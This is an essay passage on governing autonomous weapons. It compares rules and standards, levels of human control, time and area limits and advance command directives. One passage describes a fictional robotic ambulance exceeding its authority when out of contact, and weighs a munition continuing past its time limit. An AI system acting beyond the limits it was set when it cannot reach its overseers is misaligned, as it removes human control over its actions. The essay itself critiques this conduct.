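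They would also need to know which version they approved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of autonomous systems that records the state of each system's model and ties the weapons review to that state. An inspector could then check whether a munition runs the software that passed review. The register couldn't show whether the review was any good, but it would prevent a ministry from citing the approval of an earlier model for a later one.

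Wood and Hamilton argue that a review which begins only when a weapon is ready to deploy leaves officials far behind the technology, and that any defect they find forces costly changes to every version built on top of it. They propose that the United States and its NATO allies place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review continues throughout development. Companies could decide when to ask for advice, and the advisers would have no power to block anything.

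This would probably catch some problems early. An adviser might point out in the first month that the munition can't tell an airport radar from a military one, when changing the design is still cheap. Companies are also more likely to agree to the arrangement because it is voluntary. But a company in a hurry can choose not to ask for advice, and the companies most likely to do that are the ones that need it most. An adviser who has spent two years helping to design a weapon would also be a poor choice to judge it at the end. Wood and Hamilton call their proposal a concrete step and "no silver bullet", and it doesn't reduce the amount of testing required. A new version of the seeker still needs 299 trials without a failure in each environment before anyone can claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time there.

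## Can rules combine numbers with judgement?

Before an officer can use test results to decide when to launch a weapon, somebody has to turn them into instructions and decide how much of each instruction to put in numbers. Lawyers face the same choice when they write laws, and they distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles most of the answer in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves it to whoever judges the case. The UN draft's "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is a standard.

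### What rules and standards cost

In 1995 Montana dropped its numerical daytime speed limit for cars on highways and required only a speed that was reasonable for the conditions. A patrolman ticketed a man for driving at 85 miles an hour. The state's supreme court overturned his conviction in 1998 because an ordinary driver could not know which speeds were legal, and the legislature brought back numerical limits the next year.

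A numerical speed limit gives drivers certainty and protects them from unequal treatment, since police who enforce a vague standard can be lenient with some people and strict with others. But rules can be unfair too, because they exclude every circumstance not written into them. A limit of 30 allows someone to drive at 29 past a school as the children come out, but not at 35 on the same road at dawn.

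Rules are also easier to evade than standards. An army with a 30-minute limit on searches could plan 29-minute searches where five minutes would be safer, without breaking the limit. Under a standard, it would have to justify the extra time.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that whether a rule or a standard is better depends partly on how often a situation recurs. Lawmakers work out a rule once, but people have to interpret a standard every time they apply it. Numbers therefore make most sense for frequent, similar decisions, such as shooting down missiles over open sea, and less sense for an attack near a town, which may be unlike any earlier one.

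Traffic law combines numerical limits with judgement. A driver who keeps to a speed limit of 60 in thick fog can still be guilty of careless driving. Several proposals for regulating autonomous weapons combine the two in a similar way.

### Why courts put no percentage on reasonable doubt

A Nevada judge once told jurors that, on a scale of zero to ten, civil cases needed just over five and proof beyond reasonable doubt needed about seven and a half. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1983 and called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative". Judges also disagree on the figure. When Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, asked his colleagues in 1978, those who gave a percentage put it between 76% and 95%.

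Courts have several reasons not to set a numerical threshold for conviction. With a threshold of 95%, the state would be openly willing to convict people who have a one in 20 chance of being innocent. Nobody can measure a juror's confidence, so two jurors who both report 95% may have quite different doubts. A high probability can also rest on the wrong kind of evidence. Suppose 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and no witness can tell who refused to join in. Any prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but most lawyers would object to convicting one of them on that figure alone, because it would count equally against the innocent man.

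An officer who bombs a man because 90% of the people on a list are militants relies on the same kind of evidence. The parallel with courts is limited, since a commander must often decide in minutes, and soldiers may die if the commander holds back. Courts also use numbers freely in other ways. Jurors hear the odds of a chance DNA match, and many countries set a blood alcohol limit for drivers. The parallel is therefore a good argument against deciding whether to attack from a number alone, but not against using numbers as evidence or as limits.

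In 2011, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly because they treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. The appeals judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre standard the next year because the trial judges had not explained how they derived it. They found this flaw because the figure made the reasoning easy to check. Without the figure, they disagreed about what the shelling proved, and they acquitted Gotovina by three votes to two, with the dissenters arguing that the remaining evidence was enough to convict him.

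### A strict default with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, proposed a set of conditional rules instead of a single formula for every weapon. They developed the scheme further two years later in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. In their view, human control is meant to catch failures that engineered safeguards miss, ensure that courts can hold someone criminally responsible, and keep life-and-death decisions with moral agents.

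They argue that no single arrangement achieves this everywhere. The Dutch government considered it enough for commanders to exercise control while planning an attack, but this could leave a loitering weapon unsupervised for hours as the situation changed. At the other extreme, a ban on all autonomy would outlaw missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which have caused little controversy.

Each of their rules therefore has an "if" part and a "then" part. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, which they adapted from Sharkey.

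| Level | Who does what | Where they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses one | Everywhere |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Planned attacks on targets that people chose earlier; attacks on people or occupied objects where there are no civilians, as on the high seas |
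| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can override it | Purely defensive weapons that attack only objects |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Almost nowhere |

L1 and L2 are the default levels of human control. A state that wanted to use a less strict level would have to notify other states, justify the exception and get their agreement. Loitering, machine learning and swarming count in favour of the stricter levels because they can make a weapon less predictable.

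A radar-hunting munition with no radio link is at L5. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Harpy NG, a newer version of Harpy that can search for up to nine hours, as an example of what worries them. They would accept limits on time and area as a substitute for later human involvement only if the limits were so tight that the choice of target could be reliably traced to a person. They don't say how tight that is, but their discussion of Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a box drawn by its operator, suggests that it is very tight. Brimstone cannot loiter, so its operator must already believe there are targets in the box, yet they would still not make an exception for it. They point out that an early version, which could only find targets by searching a box, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that the Royal Air Force had it modified so that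 people could pick targets with a laser.

The scheme uses categories rather than quantities, so inspectors could check most of it without measuring anything. Its biggest advantage is putting the burden of proof on the state that wants more autonomy. The ICRC's 2021 proposal would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and allow others under constraints. A weapon that nobody had thought of could be legal under the ICRC's proposal, but under this scheme it would need at least L2 control until states agreed otherwise.

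Requiring consensus for exceptions is also the main difficulty, because one hostile government could refuse to exempt a rival's missile defences, and few military powers would join a treaty on those terms. The levels also describe who approves an attack but not how carefully. When software selects the target, a person's approval is L3 whether they check it for 20 seconds or study it for an hour. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to address this with separate duties on training and design, but these again raise the problem of how much understanding is enough.

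### Humanitarian law as a floor

Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, defends a vague standard, within limits. She concedes that states may interpret it very differently, but points out that they often find it easier to agree on a principle first and work out its content later.

Weapons law already works like this. It forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, though states can disagree in good faith about which weapons those are. Campaigners argued that this rule made anti-personnel mines illegal, while the United States replied that mines which destroy or deactivate themselves were not inherently unlawful. The principle immediately prohibited the extreme cases and left the less clear ones open to later argument.

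Crootof's floor limits how states may interpret control, rather than setting a minimum amount of it. It consists of the existing duties to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid excessive harm and take feasible precautions. States should reject any definition that increases control but puts soldiers and civilians in more danger. For example, a pilot over the target may have more control than somebody who launches a guided missile from far away, but the missile may be more accurate and put fewer people at risk.

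This floor can conflict with a numerical limit. Suppose a munition needs 40 minutes to find a radar, and a 30-minute limit leads the commander to shell the whole hillside. The army has obeyed the limit but probably killed more people than the munition would have. A sensible limit would need to allow for such cases. However, a commander can make almost any weapon look humane by comparing it with a worse one, and the comparison depends on a forecast by people who want to attack. The commander should therefore have to show that shelling was a real alternative, and that waiting or cancelling the attack was not.

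### Control as a sequence of decisions

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, combined definitions that states, campaigners and scholars had published between 2013 and 2021. The result has five elements, arranged around the person who decides to use the weapon:

- awareness of the weapon, its surroundings and how they will affect each other, including what the enemy may do to interfere;
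- "weaponeering", the choice of a weapon, which includes the option of rejecting an autonomous one;
- context control, meaning limits on the weapon and the mission, and any link to a human supervisor;
- prediction of what the weapon will do, which awareness and context control make possible;
- accountability for the result.

The order matters because an officer who doesn't know that a munition may attack airport radars cannot choose a sensible search area, however small the permitted maximum. Kwik also concludes that the officer must choose another weapon if legal use requires a restriction that the weapon's design doesn't allow.

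Numbers fit most naturally into context control, because an officer can order a time limit, such as stopping a munition after 30 minutes, but can't make people understand the munition by ordering them to. Kwik's context control also includes measures without numbers, such as turning off learning during a mission or closing a road to keep civilians out.

Kwik calls the decision not to use a weapon the most powerful form of control, and quotes two scholars who think it can fully make up for not understanding the weapon's effects. That seems too generous, because an officer who can refuse but doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to refuse. Kwik's framework is also better evidence of what people have asked for than of what control requires, since Kwik looked for common ground and gave every source equal weight.

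### Limits on time, area and number of attacks

The ICRC, Britain and others have proposed limits on use without giving figures. Anyone adding figures would have to consider how the limits interact.

Adding area to the earlier formula for civilian vehicles shows why. If an average of *v* vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre, the chance that at least one arrives while a munition searches *A* square kilometres for *t* hours is:

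1 − e^(−*vAt*)

In a quiet district where *v* is 0.02, or one new vehicle an hour in every 50 square kilometres, a 30-minute search of 100 square kilometres has a 63% chance of a new arrival. A two-hour search of ten square kilometres has a 33% chance. A 30-minute limit on its own would allow the first search and forbid the second, even though the first is riskier. The risk depends on area multiplied by time, so a limit on that product would work better than separate limits. To keep the chance below 5% here, the limit would have to be about 2.5 square-kilometre hours, such as half an hour over five square kilometres.

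The calculation covers only new arrivals, so it assumes that someone has already checked the area. It also requires an estimate of *v*, and commanders may be too optimistic. A treaty could avoid this by fixing cautious values for open sea, desert and areas around towns, but these would be wrong for some deserts and some towns.

A limit on the number of attacks instead caps how many wrong strikes can happen before somebody reviews the results, whatever the error rate. Each munition can strike only once, but a commander may launch 20 that share the same software flaw. If only four could strike before the review, at most four strikes could be wrong by then. The ban on cluster munitions uses the same idea, exempting only weapons with fewer than ten submunitions.

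### Commands given in advance

Another approach is for commanders to exercise their judgement before an attack, since nobody may be able to intervene during it. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, takes the idea from medicine, where patients can write down which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" before a mission. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for it, including the missions it authorises, the surroundings it assumes, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and the records the machine must keep.

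The commander would first work through the mission in simulation with lawyers and engineers, slowing down events too fast for people to follow and speeding up those too slow to hold their attention. The directive could contain numbers, but much of its value would come from this preparation. Devitt compares the process to informed consent, and argues that a commander who signs on the basis of partial information cannot be fully responsible for the outcome.

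Devitt cites extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and few conversations cover what actually happens. Events on a battlefield are at least as hard to foresee. Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can't change their minds and that militaries can restrict what the machines do. But a more basic difference is that a patient decides about his or her own body, while a commander decides about other people, who have not consented.

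In April 2026, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues used the same phrase for a different idea in *Meaningful Human Command*. They want to treat machines somewhat like junior officers under "mission command", in which a commander explains a mission's purpose and limits and lets subordinates work out how to carry it out. They argue that constant supervision loses the benefits of autonomy and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam.

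Their fictional example is a robotic vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% and is within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the route, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this but cannot get through, so it takes the detour. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves.

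Hepworth and colleagues regard this as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is, since waiting could have killed the patient. But it would be a serious failure if a munition lost its link and continued past its 30-minute limit because its commander had wanted the radar destroyed. The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon in that position to break off or seek further input. A limit that a machine may exceed when it can't reach anyone is weakest when people have the least control over the machine. If mission command is to cover weapons, each order has to specify which figures require the machine to ask a person and which require it to stop.

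Hepworth and colleagues also acknowledge that the approach depends on shared understanding between people and machines, which nobody can yet measure well. Replacing the word "control" with "command" doesn't solve this problem, because researchers still assess people's understanding with questionnaires and have not defined what understanding means for a machine.

### An order for a loitering munition

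Suppose an army combines these ideas in an order for a radar-hunting munition. The munition has no radio link, and states have agreed to allow it as an exception to the strict default.

| Question | What a number or list can fix | What the commander must judge |
|---|---|---|
| How long, how wide and how many? | Maximum time, area and strikes for each setting | Whether this mission needs tighter limits |
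| Is the picture of the area recent? | Maximum age of the photographs | Whether they show what matters |
| What may it attack? | A list of military radar types | Whether civilians nearby use similar signals |
| Does the officer understand it? | A minimum exam mark | Whether that knowledge covers this mission |
| Is the expected civilian harm excessive? | Nothing that settles it | The whole question |

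The last row is assigned to a person because the law leaves the assessment to the commander. Devitt describes this assessment as the commander's own judgement rather than compliance with an objective measure, although international courts ask what a reasonable commander would have decided. An estimate of likely deaths can inform that judgement without replacing it.

Suppose the planned search meets every limit, but 20 minutes before launch a vague report arrives that families are fleeing a nearby town and may camp beside the radar. The photographs are still recent enough and the area is still small enough, but an officer who concludes that the harm could be excessive must not launch. Meeting the limits allows the officer to consider the attack but doesn't by itself permit it, just as a speed limit of 60 doesn't permit driving at 60 in fog.

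In the opposite case, the officer is confident but the munition needs 40 minutes. A 30-minute limit still forbids the launch, but the officer could ask a superior for an exception and explain why the alternatives are worse. This takes Crootof's concern into account without letting the person who wants to attack decide alone.

After launch, the officer can no longer act on a change of mind, so the time limit determines how long a mistaken judgement can continue to do harm. A munition with a dependable link to the officer could therefore have a longer limit than one without, even if their seekers were identical.

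Several people may also share the judgement. In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Merel Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound through cloud at night. The pilot never sees the target and presses the release when the computer suggests it, but intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already examined the target and estimated the harm. Tested alone, the pilot would look like the operator who fires whenever a light comes on. Ekelhof concludes that control is spread across the organisation. For the munition, the order should name who makes each judgement in the table, or each person may assume that somebody else has made it.

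### Floors that become targets and standards that excuse anything

People who distrust numerical limits expect officers to treat a minimum requirement as sufficient for approving an attack. Suppose the limits alone would stop 80% of unjustified attacks, and an officer's independent judgement would also stop 80%. Together they would let through 4%. If officers approved every attack within the limits, 20% would get through. The reported casualty limits in Gaza suggest that this can happen, because officers said they used those figures instead of weighing each case.

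Two checks also block more justified attacks than one. If each independently blocked 10% of them, together they would block 19%. Militaries will object, with some reason, because soldiers may die when a justified attack is blocked.

Human Rights Watch (2016) would reject the compromise for weapons that operate without meaningful human control, arguing that only a prohibition can guarantee such control. A ban would be easier to enforce than a table of limits, and would leave commanders no numerical limit to treat as a target. But it would also rule out attacks whose consequences a commander may foresee very well, such as the two-hour search of empty ocean for a warship.

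People who distrust standards point out that a commander can describe almost any decision as appropriate afterwards, and the Gotovina appeal shows how hard it can be to prove otherwise. Numerical limits cannot remove this problem, but they reduce how many decisions depend on a commander's word. If a munition searched for 50 minutes under a 30-minute limit, prosecutors would not need to show what a reasonable commander would have done.

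Inspectors could look for both problems in the records. Search times should vary if commanders choose them to suit each mission, so if most are between 28 and 30 minutes, the limit has probably become a target. A long, unbroken run of approvals would be another warning sign, although the planners may have rejected the bad attacks earlier.
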